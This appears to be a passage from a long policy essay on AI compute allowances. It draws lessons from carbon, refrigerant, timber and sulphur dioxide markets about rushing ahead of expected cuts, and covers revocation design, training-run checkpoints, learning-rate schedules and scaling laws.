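The European carbon market has a rule that cancels allowances automatically. Under the version the EU adopted in 2018, if companies have saved more than 833 million allowances in total, the EU holds back part of the next auctions and puts those allowances in a reserve. The amount held back each year was 24% of the total saved, due to fall to 12% in 2024. From 2023, the EU would permanently cancel any allowances in the reserve beyond the number auctioned in the previous year. Companies keep the allowances they have saved.

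Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, found that this rule could make a climate policy increase emissions. Suppose a government announces that it will close coal plants many years from now. Companies expect to need fewer allowances then, so they save fewer today and emit more. Because companies save fewer allowances, the EU cancels fewer, and total emissions can rise too.

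The same thing could happen with compute. Take the earlier market, with 100 allowances this year and 52 next year, and ignore interest. Suppose the regulator holds back half an allowance next year for each one that companies save this year. Companies save 32 and use 68 units in each year, a total of 136. If the government then announces a ban on releasing certain models next year, which will reduce next year's demand for compute by 12 units at any price, companies save only 24. They use 76 units this year and 64 next year, a total of 140.

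The ban has raised this year's use by eight units and the total by four. In the formula that Gerlagh and colleagues derive, each unit of expected future reduction in demand raises total use by

δ ÷ (η + 1 − δ).

δ is the share of savings that the regulator holds back, here one-half. η is the percentage by which the price rises if companies use one unit less this year, divided by the same percentage for next year. It is 1 in the example, so the formula gives one-third of a unit, or four units for a reduction of 12. Had the government surprised companies with the ban next year, they would already have saved 32 and the total would have stayed at 136.

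In a simulation of the European carbon market, a policy announced in 2020 to cut demand for allowances by a million tonnes in 2048 or later raised total emissions by 0.86 million tonnes. A policy that took effect in 2020 without warning reduced them by 0.97 million tonnes. These figures assume that companies plan up to several decades ahead and that prices rise by 5% a year, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. AI companies are unlikely to plan their training as far ahead as 2048, but a rule that held back allowances every few months could have the same effect within the period they do plan for.

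Gerlagh and colleagues suggest reducing the supply of allowances when announcing the policy. This works well for carbon, because the main concern is the total, but less well for compute. In the example, issuing three fewer allowances next year brings the total back to 136, but companies still use 74 units this year instead of 68. To prevent any shift towards this year, the regulator would have to issue 12 fewer, the same number that the ban makes unnecessary.

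A large company could also exploit the threshold at which the regulator starts holding allowances back. If the total number of saved allowances is slightly below that threshold, the company could buy enough to push up the price. Others would use less, and savings would cross the threshold. The regulator would then cancel a large number of allowances, and the company could sell its own at a profit. Gerlagh and colleagues recommend adjusting supply to the price, for example by auctioning gradually fewer allowances as the price falls. An AI market with a few dominant buyers would be particularly easy to manipulate.

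A compute cap tied to measured ability could cause a different kind of rush. Sinn recalls that Texan farmers who shared a pool of oil had reason to pump it before their neighbours did. Alder and Birch would be in much the same position if an advance by either brought a cut for both. Each would want to finish its model before the other triggered the cut.

### What companies can do early

Training is the obvious work to move ahead of an expected cut. A company can start with unfinished data, skip some of the small experiments that would have improved the run, or use more chips to finish sooner. All three waste compute, but a wasteful run may be better than none.

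A company can also generate data for training that it isn't yet allowed to do. AI Futures Project counts this among the biggest weaknesses of a pause enforced by making companies use all their compute for outside customers. By the rules of thumb given earlier, a model with 500 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to write 20 trillion tokens, a third of what it takes to train such a model on them. A developer would throw much of the output away, so it could need a good deal more compute. If allowances covered only training, the company could generate the data without using any allowances.

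Chips take longer to obtain, so buying them early requires more notice. A developer expecting a limit on chips would order as many as it could before the limit began. A developer expecting a cut in FLOP allowances might also order more chips, so that it could use its allowances before the cut. Chip rents would probably rise before the cut and fall after it, when developers had less use for the extra chips.

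Releases are the quickest to bring forward and perhaps the most worrying. If a company expects new deployment rules to exempt models already in use, it can shorten its testing and release a model a few weeks early. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Rushing to use allowances does more damage in AI than in most markets because the trained model remains after the allowances are used up. Birch can run the model with far less compute than it took to train, and can use it to write code and data for the next one. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that containing a dangerous model would require monitoring even small clusters of chips able to run it. That could be prohibitively difficult, and it would be much easier not to train the model.

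Limits on deployment could reduce the rush to use allowances before an expected cut. Suppose there is a 50% chance of revocation, and that Birch would then also have to stop running anything it had trained this year. If nearly all the value of training comes after New Year, revocation would make an allowance used now as worthless as a saved one, so Birch has no reason to hurry and goes back to using 50 units. If it could still get half the value from its new models after revocation, it would use 60. But such a rule would interrupt customers who relied on those models, and it wouldn't stop others from running copies they had already downloaded.

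### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give no notice. In the model, a revocation that Birch doesn't expect removes 50 units, more than any revocation it anticipates. AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to test rules in advance so they can apply them at very short notice. It also thinks the US government could impose a pause with almost no preparation, then replace it with something better. Such a pause would leave companies little time to react while officials worked out the details.

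However, once a government has revoked allowances without warning, companies expect it to do so again. If Birch now sees a 20% chance of revocation every year, it will use 56 units early instead of 50, even in years when the government plans no revocation. A surprise revocation also gives people no chance to point out mistakes in the rule before it takes effect, and it would probably come partway through some training runs. The plan is also hard to keep secret if a legislature has to vote on it.

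If a cut is based on allowances held at a date before the announcement, a company can't reduce its loss by using allowances quickly afterwards. Suppose the regulator announces in November that each company will lose half the allowances it received in January, regardless of how many it has used since. Birch received 100, so it may use 50 over the two years. If it had known this from the start, it would have used 25 this year. If it had instead expected to lose half of the allowances it had left at New Year, it would have used 60. Companies that expect a cut therefore have a reason to save allowances if the cut is based on the number issued, but to use them sooner if it is based on the number left.

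The cost falls on companies that acted in good faith. If Birch has used 67 units by November, it already owes 17 allowances and has to buy them or give them up from next year's allocation. It would have reason to sue. The regulator also needs reliable records going back to January. Measuring unused balances on an earlier date would be a poor substitute, since companies would learn to keep their balances low all the time.

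Limits on monthly use are easier to defend, because they are set in advance and apply to everyone. If Birch may use no more than five units a month, it can use at most 60 in a year. If it hears in October of a revocation at New Year, it can use only 15 more units before then. The limit would hardly affect steady inference, but it obstructs normal training. A 90-unit run that would take 100 days needs about 27 units a month. At five units a month it would take a year and a half, and by then a shorter run with newer methods would have surpassed it.

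The regulator could also let companies trade their monthly limits. Alder could then buy enough for its run while Birch used less, and the industry as a whole still couldn't rush. But Alder would have to find sellers every month, and a competitor might refuse to sell when its run was nearly finished.

Gradual cuts work because the amount of use moved forward grows faster than the size of the cut. Birch moves less than a third of a unit forward if each saved allowance will cover 10% less next year, compared with ten units if it will cover half as much. Better algorithms also help, because losing a tenth of an allowance's coverage is no reason to hurry if the allowance will achieve three times as much next year. Oil owners have no such gain, and may still extract sooner if they expect a tax to rise slowly but for long enough.

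Gradual cuts, however, may accomplish very little. When algorithms improve threefold in a year, a cap that falls by 10% still permits 2.7 times as much effective computing as the year before. And if evaluators discover that a model is dangerous, nobody will want to wait for ten annual cuts.

For ordinary tightening, it is probably best to announce a lower future cap and let companies keep at least some of the allowances they have saved. Companies then have a reason to use less straight away. A monthly limit, if loose enough for a normal training run, would guard against companies using their saved allowances all at once. Unannounced cuts are better kept for emergencies, when the danger of a rush outweighs the damage to companies' trust.

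### When governments can change their minds

Announcements affect timing only as far as companies believe them. Even if a government sincerely promises never to revoke saved allowances, the promise becomes harder to keep as companies save more and algorithms improve, because the savings become more dangerous. Birch can foresee this, so it may put the chance of revocation at 20% despite the promise and use more of its allowances now.

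Sinn saw a similar difficulty with oil. A carbon tax that started high and then fell would encourage owners to delay extraction, but he doubted a government could credibly commit to lowering it while the public was becoming more worried about the climate. The equivalent for AI would be a strict cap now with a promise to relax it later. Companies would have to believe governments would keep that promise even as models became more capable.

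A company may doubt a government's threat to lower the cap, just as it may doubt a promise to protect its saved allowances. AI Futures Project warns that a government that waits until AI is more advanced to slow it down may change its mind in the meantime. Suppose Birch has 60 allowances and hears that next year's allocation will fall from 60 to 20, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will abandon the plan. It saves 10 allowances instead of the 20 it would save if it were sure of the cut, so it uses 50 this year instead of 40. Doubting the promise also brings computing forward, because the company hurries to use its savings.

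A legislature could make its commitments more believable by writing them into the statute and requiring long notice or a large majority to change them, but this would slow the government down in an emergency. Issuing allowances quarterly would keep the stakes small, but Birch then couldn't be sure of finishing a training run that needs 90 allowances.

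## What holders did before earlier restrictions

Nobody can yet observe how AI companies prepare for a cut in compute allowances, but other groups have had time to react to restrictions they saw coming, including Chinese buyers of AI chips, European importers of refrigerants, American landowners and American power companies. The records of what they did are fairly good, but the evidence of why they did it is usually much weaker.

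### AI chips before the export rules

In October 2023 the US government announced tighter limits on selling AI chips to China, due to take effect on 17 November. Nvidia had already filled that year's Chinese orders and was trying to deliver some of the next year's before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2023). Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had ordered more than $5bn of chips for 2024. On 24 October, however, Nvidia disclosed that the rules applied immediately. This shortened the notice period from a month to about a week, leaving little time for early deliveries.

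Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for possible US restrictions on the H20 too, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report based on unnamed sources. They asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, worth more than $12bn, and ideally wanted them by the end of May 2025. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth by the time the US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April.

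Other accounts differ. TechNode (2025) summarises the same Nikkei report as saying the three firms had secured a million chips, but adds that some may not have arrived. The Information, a technology news site, put Chinese companies' H20 orders at $16bn or more in the first three months of 2025. At the $12,000 a chip implied by the Nikkei figures, that would be about 1.3 million chips.

The buyers' motive is less certain than the orders themselves. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) cites The Information's two unnamed sources, who said that the buyers wanted to get ahead of a ban. But The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* cites a February Reuters report that orders were surging because of demand for the low-cost AI models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Both explanations could be true. The request for a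 year's supply within months is better evidence of a rush than the size of the orders, although a company with booming demand might also want its chips at once.

Nvidia's accounts aren't enough to measure the rush by Chinese companies to buy chips before a possible ban. Fortune (2025) reports that quarterly sales billed to China fell from $3.7bn to $2.8bn in a year, but a billing address doesn't show where chips go. Customers billed in Singapore bought $10.1bn, and Nvidia said that almost all of those products went elsewhere. One would also have to estimate what Chinese companies would have bought without the threat of a ban.

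### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It was the closest any government has come to a compute quota. The rule divided the world into three groups. A short list of trusted countries could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Mondaq reports that a country could receive up to twice as much if it gave the United States satisfactory security commitments.

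Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The default allocation therefore equaled about 50,000 H100s, enough for five of the 10,000-chip training runs described earlier at once. The rule limited how many chips a country could import but not how long it could run them, and countries couldn't trade their allocations.

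Licensed exports would count against the destination country's allocation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security set up a "country allocation dashboard" on its website. Each allocation covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so a country's buyers could in principle use it all in the first year. If the Bureau granted licences in the order that exporters applied, buyers would have had good reason to hurry, because they shared the allocation with their competitors.

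The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May, and shipments already on their way could finish under the old rules until 16 June. Exports counted against the allocations from 13 January, according to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA. This would have weakened the incentive to buy during the delay. A country that had imported 40,000 H100s by 15 May would have had room for only 10,000 more, instead of the full 50,000. Buying early would have increased its total only if it could import more than 50,000 before the deadline.

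The allocations never limited a sale, because on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Any buyer who had hurried to buy before the limits applied was in the same position as Birch when it uses allowances early to avoid a revocation that never happens.

In January 2026, the US government agreed to consider licences for selling certain chips to China, but it capped the total processing performance of each product shipped there at half the amount shipped to American customers. The cap rises as American sales grow, so buyers can't know in advance how many chips it will allow.

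### Refrigerants before the European quotas

Better figures exist for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. In April 2014 the EU adopted a limit on sales of HFCs by producers and importers, which would take effect on 1 January 2015 and fall by 79% by 2030. Gas imported in 2014 needed no quota, and its owners could sell or use it later.

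Importers reported 122,781 tonnes of HFCs in bulk for 2014, about 90% more than in 2013, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015). That is an increase of roughly 58,000 tonnes, close to a normal year's imports. Some of it replaced falling European production, and HFC exports rose by about 20%. Even so, the supply of HFCs within the EU rose by about half. (The agency's summary also gives a figure of 90% for this, but its detailed account says 50% by weight and 51% by effect on the climate.)

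The timing suggests stockpiling, which the agency thinks is the most likely explanation, but nobody measured the stocks. The number of companies reporting also tripled, to 468. Most of the new companies imported equipment that already contained the gas, which the bulk figure excludes, but others imported the gas itself, and some of these may have done so for years without reporting it. In early 2016, EFCTC, a trade body for makers of the gases, was still calling for checks on the size of the stockpiles and cited suggestions that they might have reached tens of thousands of tonnes (EFCTC 2016).

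The EU based established companies' initial quotas on sales in 2009–2012, so importing more in 2014 couldn't have earned them larger ones. They still had a reason to import more that year, because gas already on the market was exempt. Newcomers had an especially strong reason, because they would receive only small quotas and 2014 was their last chance to import as much as they liked.

The following year's figures are also consistent with stockpiling. Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* reports that in 2015 the supply of HFCs fell by 29% and bulk imports of all fluorinated gases fell by 40%. According to the European Environment Agency, sales were 8% under the legal limit that year and 4% under it the next, as expected if customers were using gas they already had. But supply in 2015 was still almost 12% above its 2013 level, so companies hadn't simply moved a fixed quantity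 of imports forward by a year. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs* reports a belief that the stockpile prevented the price rises experts had predicted. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Some companies in the same market saved instead of rushing. From 2017, importers of equipment would need quota authorisations for the gas inside it, and several built up a reserve beforehand. They could do this because the authorisations would still be valid when the requirement began.

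### Landowners and the woodpecker

The most careful study of early action is about landowners cutting timber. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the south-eastern United States, and the Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage its habitat. Owners with no woodpeckers on their land can cut their trees, but may lose that right if some arrive. From 1985, federal guidelines required owners to protect 60–300 acres for each colony, which meant giving up timber worth between $30,000 and $200,000.

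Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, describe the owner's choice with a model much like Birch's. It pays to cut early if

γ × δ × (B − A) > C.

γ is the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land, and δ is the chance that the government then finds them. B is the value of the timber, A is what the land could still earn under the restriction (from selling pine needles as mulch, for example), and C is the cost of cutting before the trees are ready. If the restriction would cost $200,000 and the combined chance is 10%, the owner should cut early whenever doing so costs less than $20,000.

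They tested this on 1,199 privately owned plots in North Carolina that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the surveys. For each plot, the economists counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles and estimated how the count affected the chance of a harvest. They allowed for the age and species of the trees, the quality of the land, the type of owner and the value of the timber.

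A 50-year-old forest stand with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of harvest over the period. With 171 colonies, the average in the area with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9%. Having many colonies nearby also lowered the average age at harvest by 2.5 to 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly early. The average would also have fallen by three years if one owner in ten had cut at 40 years instead of 70.

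They estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine to avoid the law, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The law also stopped owners from cutting where woodpeckers already lived, but they couldn't measure how much habitat that saved, so they can't show whether the law helped or harmed the bird overall.

Lueck and Michael measured what owners did and inferred their motive from how close they were to woodpeckers. The 5-mile result is in the predicted direction but isn't statistically significant, perhaps because some of the closest owners already had woodpeckers and couldn't legally cut. Lueck and Michael also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. Some of their results would miss the 5% threshold under the more usual two-tailed test. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found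 that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

Early cutting may have declined when the government became more flexible. From 1995, owners in part of North Carolina could join a "Safe Harbor" programme. They agreed to protect the woodpeckers they already had, and the government promised not to add restrictions if more arrived. In a working paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) surveyed 530 landowners about the years 1993–97 and found little evidence of early cutting.

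The apparent improvement might reflect a difference in which owners were sampled, rather than a credible promise having stopped the rush. The later survey covered only owners outside the timber industry, whereas timber companies owned 29% of the earlier plots. Michael (1998) found in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* that industrial owners responded to the threat of restrictions and other owners didn't.

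A shorter warning can cause a much sharper rush. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report from 1999, when North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year.

### Sulphur dioxide allowances, 2003 to 2011

American power companies, by contrast, had a reason to save their allowances. Under a 1990 law, each allowance covered a ton of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and companies could save allowances indefinitely. Ellerman and Montero, in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, compared the market's first seven years with a model of efficient saving and found a surprisingly close match. Because companies were already saving sensibly, large savings in later years wouldn't, by themselves, show that they were reacting to a new rule.

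At the end of 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed large cuts to emissions in the eastern states, and it issued the final Clean Air Interstate Rule in 2005. The rule kept the number of allowances the same but reduced how much the later ones covered. An allowance dated 2009 or earlier would still cover a full ton, whenever its owner used it. One dated 2010–2014 would cover half a ton, and one dated after 2014 would cover about a third of a ton.

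Suppose that avoiding a ton of emissions would cost $600 in 2010. An allowance dated 2010, which covers half a ton, would then be worth $300, and one saved from 2009, which still covers a full ton, would be worth $600. At 10% interest, the saved allowance would be worth $545 in 2009, so a power station that could avoid a ton for $400 that year should do so and save the allowance. If saved allowances had also lost half their coverage, the allowance would have been worth only $273 in 2009, and the power station would have done better to use it.

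The distinction would matter as much for compute. Suppose Birch receives 60 allowances this year, each covering one unit, and 60 next year, each covering half a unit. If saved allowances keep their full value, Birch saves 15 this year and uses 45 units in both years. If saved allowances also fall to half a unit, it saves none and uses 60 units this year. The cut in new allowances is the same under both rules, but Birch reduces its computing before the cut begins only if saved allowances keep their value.

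The power companies' allowances kept their advantage only as long as the rule survived in court. In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in *North Carolina v. EPA*. One dispute was whether the EPA had authority to reduce how much the original allowances covered. On rehearing, the court let the rule stand while the EPA wrote a replacement, as *Lack of Judicial CAIR* (2013) recounts. In 2011 the EPA issued the replacement, which created new allowances and gave companies no credit for the old ones they had saved.

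Such rulings can move prices even if the companies' emissions and costs haven't changed. Suppose a saved allowance will be worth $600 if the rule survives and $100 if it is struck down. If traders think the two outcomes are equally likely, they will pay about $350, ignoring interest, and a ruling either way will then move the price by $250.

The actual price hardly moved for a decade and then rose steeply, according to an extract from Schmalensee and Stavins in slides for the CFTC, the American futures regulator. It peaked at around $1,600 a ton in December 2005, having mostly been below $200 before the proposal. The proposal wasn't the only cause, because hurricanes had also pushed up the price of natural gas that year, which made coal more attractive. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins attribute the market's later collapse to the court decisions and the EPA's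 response to them.

Changes to the sulphur dioxide rules wiped out about $3bn in the value of allowances that power companies held, according to an analysis by Fraas and Richardson reported in Power Magazine. Companies that had cut emissions early to save allowances lost most of the reward, and could reasonably save less the next time a regulator promised to honour old allowances. Resources for the Future's *The Mixed History of EPA Management of Banked Emissions Allowances* explains that the agency faced a dilemma, because saving allowances makes a market cheaper to run but makes future pollution less certain.

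### What carries over to training compute

None of these holders was in quite the position of an AI developer, which can't store chip time and can't compute faster than its chips allow. The closest equivalents to what they did are:

| Case | What holders could do early | What limited them | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Buy hardware that would last for years | Rules that took effect before all the chips had arrived | Buying chips before a cap on chips |
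| HFCs | Import gas and keep it | Storage space and money | Generating training data to keep |
| Timber | Cut trees that nobody could put back | The loss from cutting young trees | Releasing a model's weights |
| Sulphur dioxide | Emit less and save allowances | The cost of cutting emissions | Computing less and saving allowances |

The evidence on chips and HFCs applies most directly to a cap on chip numbers, because buyers could keep both goods and use them after the restriction began. A cap on training FLOP would probably cause a smaller rush before it took effect. HFC importers could nearly double their purchases in a year, but a developer whose chips are already in use can't expand its training so easily.

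The woodpecker study is the best evidence that owners respond to a restriction that might never reach them. The effect it found, about seven percentage points over several years, is little help in estimating the size of a rush among a handful of AI companies, each of which might stand to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Landowners could also wait for a clear sign of danger, because felling a stand takes little time. A developer whose training run takes 100 days would start too late if it waited for such a sign, so it would have to act on suspicion.

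The incentive in the sulphur dioxide rule is the most applicable to compute allowances because it doesn't depend on storage or spare capacity. Companies save the allowances themselves, and a regulator can choose whether old ones keep their value. However, a ton of sulphur dioxide does about as much damage whenever a power station emits it, while a saved compute allowance can be used to do more as algorithms improve. A regulator that copied the EPA's generous treatment of old allowances would reduce computing now but might face a larger burst of it later.

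The known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and economists write about restrictions that seem to have set off a rush, and seldom about those that people quietly waited for. The four cases therefore show that early action happens, but not how often.

Earlier restrictions also provide little evidence about work that is half finished when a restriction takes effect. A landowner who stops cutting can still sell the trees already cut, and a power station that runs short of allowances has already sold the electricity it generated. But a developer that runs out of allowances on day 60 of a 100-day training run has spent most of the money and may have nothing it can sell.

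## What happens when a training run or a deployed model loses its allowances

Suppose Birch is training a model on 100,000 chips. The run needs 100 units of compute and uses one a day. On day 60, the regulator cancels the allowances Birch was keeping for the remaining 40 units. Birch can stop within minutes and lose almost no work, but whether it has a model to sell depends on what stage the run has reached and how Birch set up the run.

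### The stages of a run

Before a large run, a developer collects and cleans its data, tests design changes on small models, and checks that the chips and software work together. A developer that loses its allowances at this stage keeps the data and experimental results, so it mainly loses time.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. UA.News describes this as the longest and most expensive stage. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

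To turn the base model into a product, the developer trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, which is inference, and OpenAI now monitors far more of these attempts than it did before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If the attempts in Birch's run needed ten units, monitoring them would need about two more. A developer short of allowances might be tempted to skip the monitoring, so a regulator would do well to exempt monitoring from the cap.

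Testing needs much less compute than pretraining, but a careful company can't release a model without it. If Birch lost allowances just before testing, it could be left with a nearly finished model that nobody had checked. To prevent this, the regulator could require developers to have enough allowances for testing in reserve before they start a training run.

### What a checkpoint stores

Pausing a training run is technically routine because developers save checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights, the position in the data and the number of steps completed. It also stores running averages of each weight's recent adjustments, which the training software uses to calculate the next adjustment. In a common set-up this takes about 14 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of a model with 500 billion weights takes up about 7 terabytes, which is very little for a data centre. The developer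 can load the checkpoint months later and resume training from the same point.

Companies save checkpoints often because failures are common in large clusters. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), now rather old, describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. The run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, but the chips still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. If Birch saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour's work, or about $250,000 of chip time at $2.50 a chip-hour.

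Restarting can be harder, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model may run code or use the internet. After the July attack, OpenAI halted the research runs in which its frontier models could do these things. It examined each workload before letting it resume, and on 18 August a significant number were still waiting for stricter security, even though their checkpoints had presumably stayed intact.

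### The cost of waiting

At $2.50 an hour each, 100,000 chips cost $6m a day. Two idle weeks would cost $84m, and six would cost $252m. This number of chips is realistic, since OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train the model it released in September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A paused run needn't leave its chips idle, though. Anthropic has consistently had more customer demand than it can serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A company in that position could use the chips to serve customers instead, unless the regulator had cut deployment allowances too or the extra customers ran out. AI Futures Project notes that if a pause required companies to use all their compute for outside customers, they would have to leave any surplus idle. Birch could therefore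 waste at most the $6m a day on these chips, and would probably waste less.

Birch usually can't return the chips. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon's cloud division by April 2036 and must pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract, and a regulator's cut to Anthropic's allowances presumably wouldn't count. If the minimum applies only to the whole period, Anthropic could make up for a six-week pause by spending more later, but it might never make up for a permanent cut.

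Terms like these cover most of Anthropic's compute. Its contracts with Google and Microsoft also require payment "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Reuters found that about 80% of at least $518bn in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable whatever the company used, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). (The Reuters figures come from an earlier draft of the company's prospectus.)

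Staff are easier to redeploy for a few weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has been moving more than 100 people to safety and security work while its next model is delayed, on top of the dozens it had already moved. If a pause lasted a year, some specialists would probably leave for a company that was still training models.

The model itself also ages. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it falls by about 12% in six weeks. A run that hasn't started can use all the new methods. A run that is 60% complete can use them only for the remainder, and some changes to the model's design would mean starting again. After a long enough pause, starting again is cheaper anyway. Suppose Birch has done a fraction f of the computing, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. Finishing takes 1 − f of the original compute,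 while a new run after t years takes 1 ÷ g^t, so Birch should abandon the checkpoint once

t > ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln g.

| Share of the run complete | Pause after which starting again takes less compute, if g = 3 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4 months |
| 60% | 10 months |
| 90% | 25 months |

The formula assumes that new methods can't help the rest of the old run at all, so a real checkpoint should stay useful for somewhat longer. Commercially, it may be out of date much sooner. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A model delayed by ten months could well be behind several rivals at release.

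### Learning-rate schedules

Birch might prefer to release the model it has. Its quality depends a good deal on the learning rate, which determines how far the software moves the weights at each step. A high rate produces fast progress but keeps the weights from settling on good values. Lowering the rate towards the end of training lets them settle, which noticeably reduces the model's errors. The plan for raising and lowering the rate is called the learning-rate schedule.

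For years the usual choice was a cosine schedule, which fixes the end of the run in advance. After a short warm-up, the rate falls along a curve:

rate on day t = low + ½ × (high − low) × (1 + cos(πt ÷ T)),

where T is the planned length. If the lowest rate is a tenth of the highest, then on day 60 of 100 the rate is still 41% of its peak. Birch's checkpoint would therefore be worse than a model that Birch had planned from the start to finish on day 60. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this effect in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and recommended matching the schedule to the amount of data.

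The alternative is to hold the learning rate steady for most of the run and lower it only in a final wind-down, which can start from any checkpoint. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) found that this worked about as well as the cosine schedule, at least for fairly small models, and that a wind-down over the last fifth of the run was ample. At that length, Birch could stop normal training on day 60 and use 15 more units to wind down, for a total of 75. If it couldn't get even 15 allowances, it could average the weights of its last few checkpoints, which takes almost no compute and gives some of the same benefit.

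Large developers have adopted versions of this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, holding the learning rate steady for the first 10 trillion and gradually reducing it over the other 5.5 trillion. The reduction took up about 35% of the run, much more than a fifth, so 15 units may be too few for a model meant to compete at the frontier.

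In *Straight to Zero* (2025), Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights and lowered the learning rate in a straight line, either to zero or to a tenth of its peak. The model whose rate fell to zero did better even when it trained on 60% less data. A company that doesn't know when it will have to stop training can't plan such a decline from the start. An uncertain cap may therefore harm even runs that the regulator never interrupts.

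### How much worse is a model trained on half the data?

Hoffmann and colleagues also published a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For the earlier example of a model with 500 billion weights, the formula predicts a loss of 1.810 after 20 trillion tokens and 1.827 after 10 trillion. Twice as much data improves the loss by less than 1%.

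Closing even that small gap another way would be expensive. To reach 1.810 with only 10 trillion tokens, Birch would need a model with about 4.2 times as many weights. That model would cost roughly 4.2 times as much to run for every customer, and training it would use about twice as much compute as the full run that Birch couldn't finish.

These figures are quite uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and estimated different constants for the formula. With their constants, the gap is 0.008 instead of 0.017, and a model with 1.9 times as many weights would close it. Both sets of constants come from older models trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, a fortieth of the data in the example, and cover only pretraining. They also assume that each model completes its learning-rate schedule, so a checkpoint halfway through a cosine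 schedule would do worse than either version of the formula predicts.

Small differences can matter a lot in long tasks. If one mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right will complete it about 37% of the time, and one that gets 98.5% right will complete it about 22% of the time. Loss doesn't convert directly into a rate of mistakes, so these percentages are only illustrative. Customers can switch to a better model, so a developer whose model is slightly worse than its rivals' may have to charge much less for it.

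Even so, a half-trained model can be valuable. Birch could wind it down, give it some later training and sell it cheaply, or use it to write training data for its successor. A base model on its own is hard to sell, so if Birch could buy only 25 allowances, it might use 15 for the wind-down and ten for later training and tests, rather than spend all 25 on pretraining a better base model.

### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

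Two companies reported slowing their own training in 2026. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

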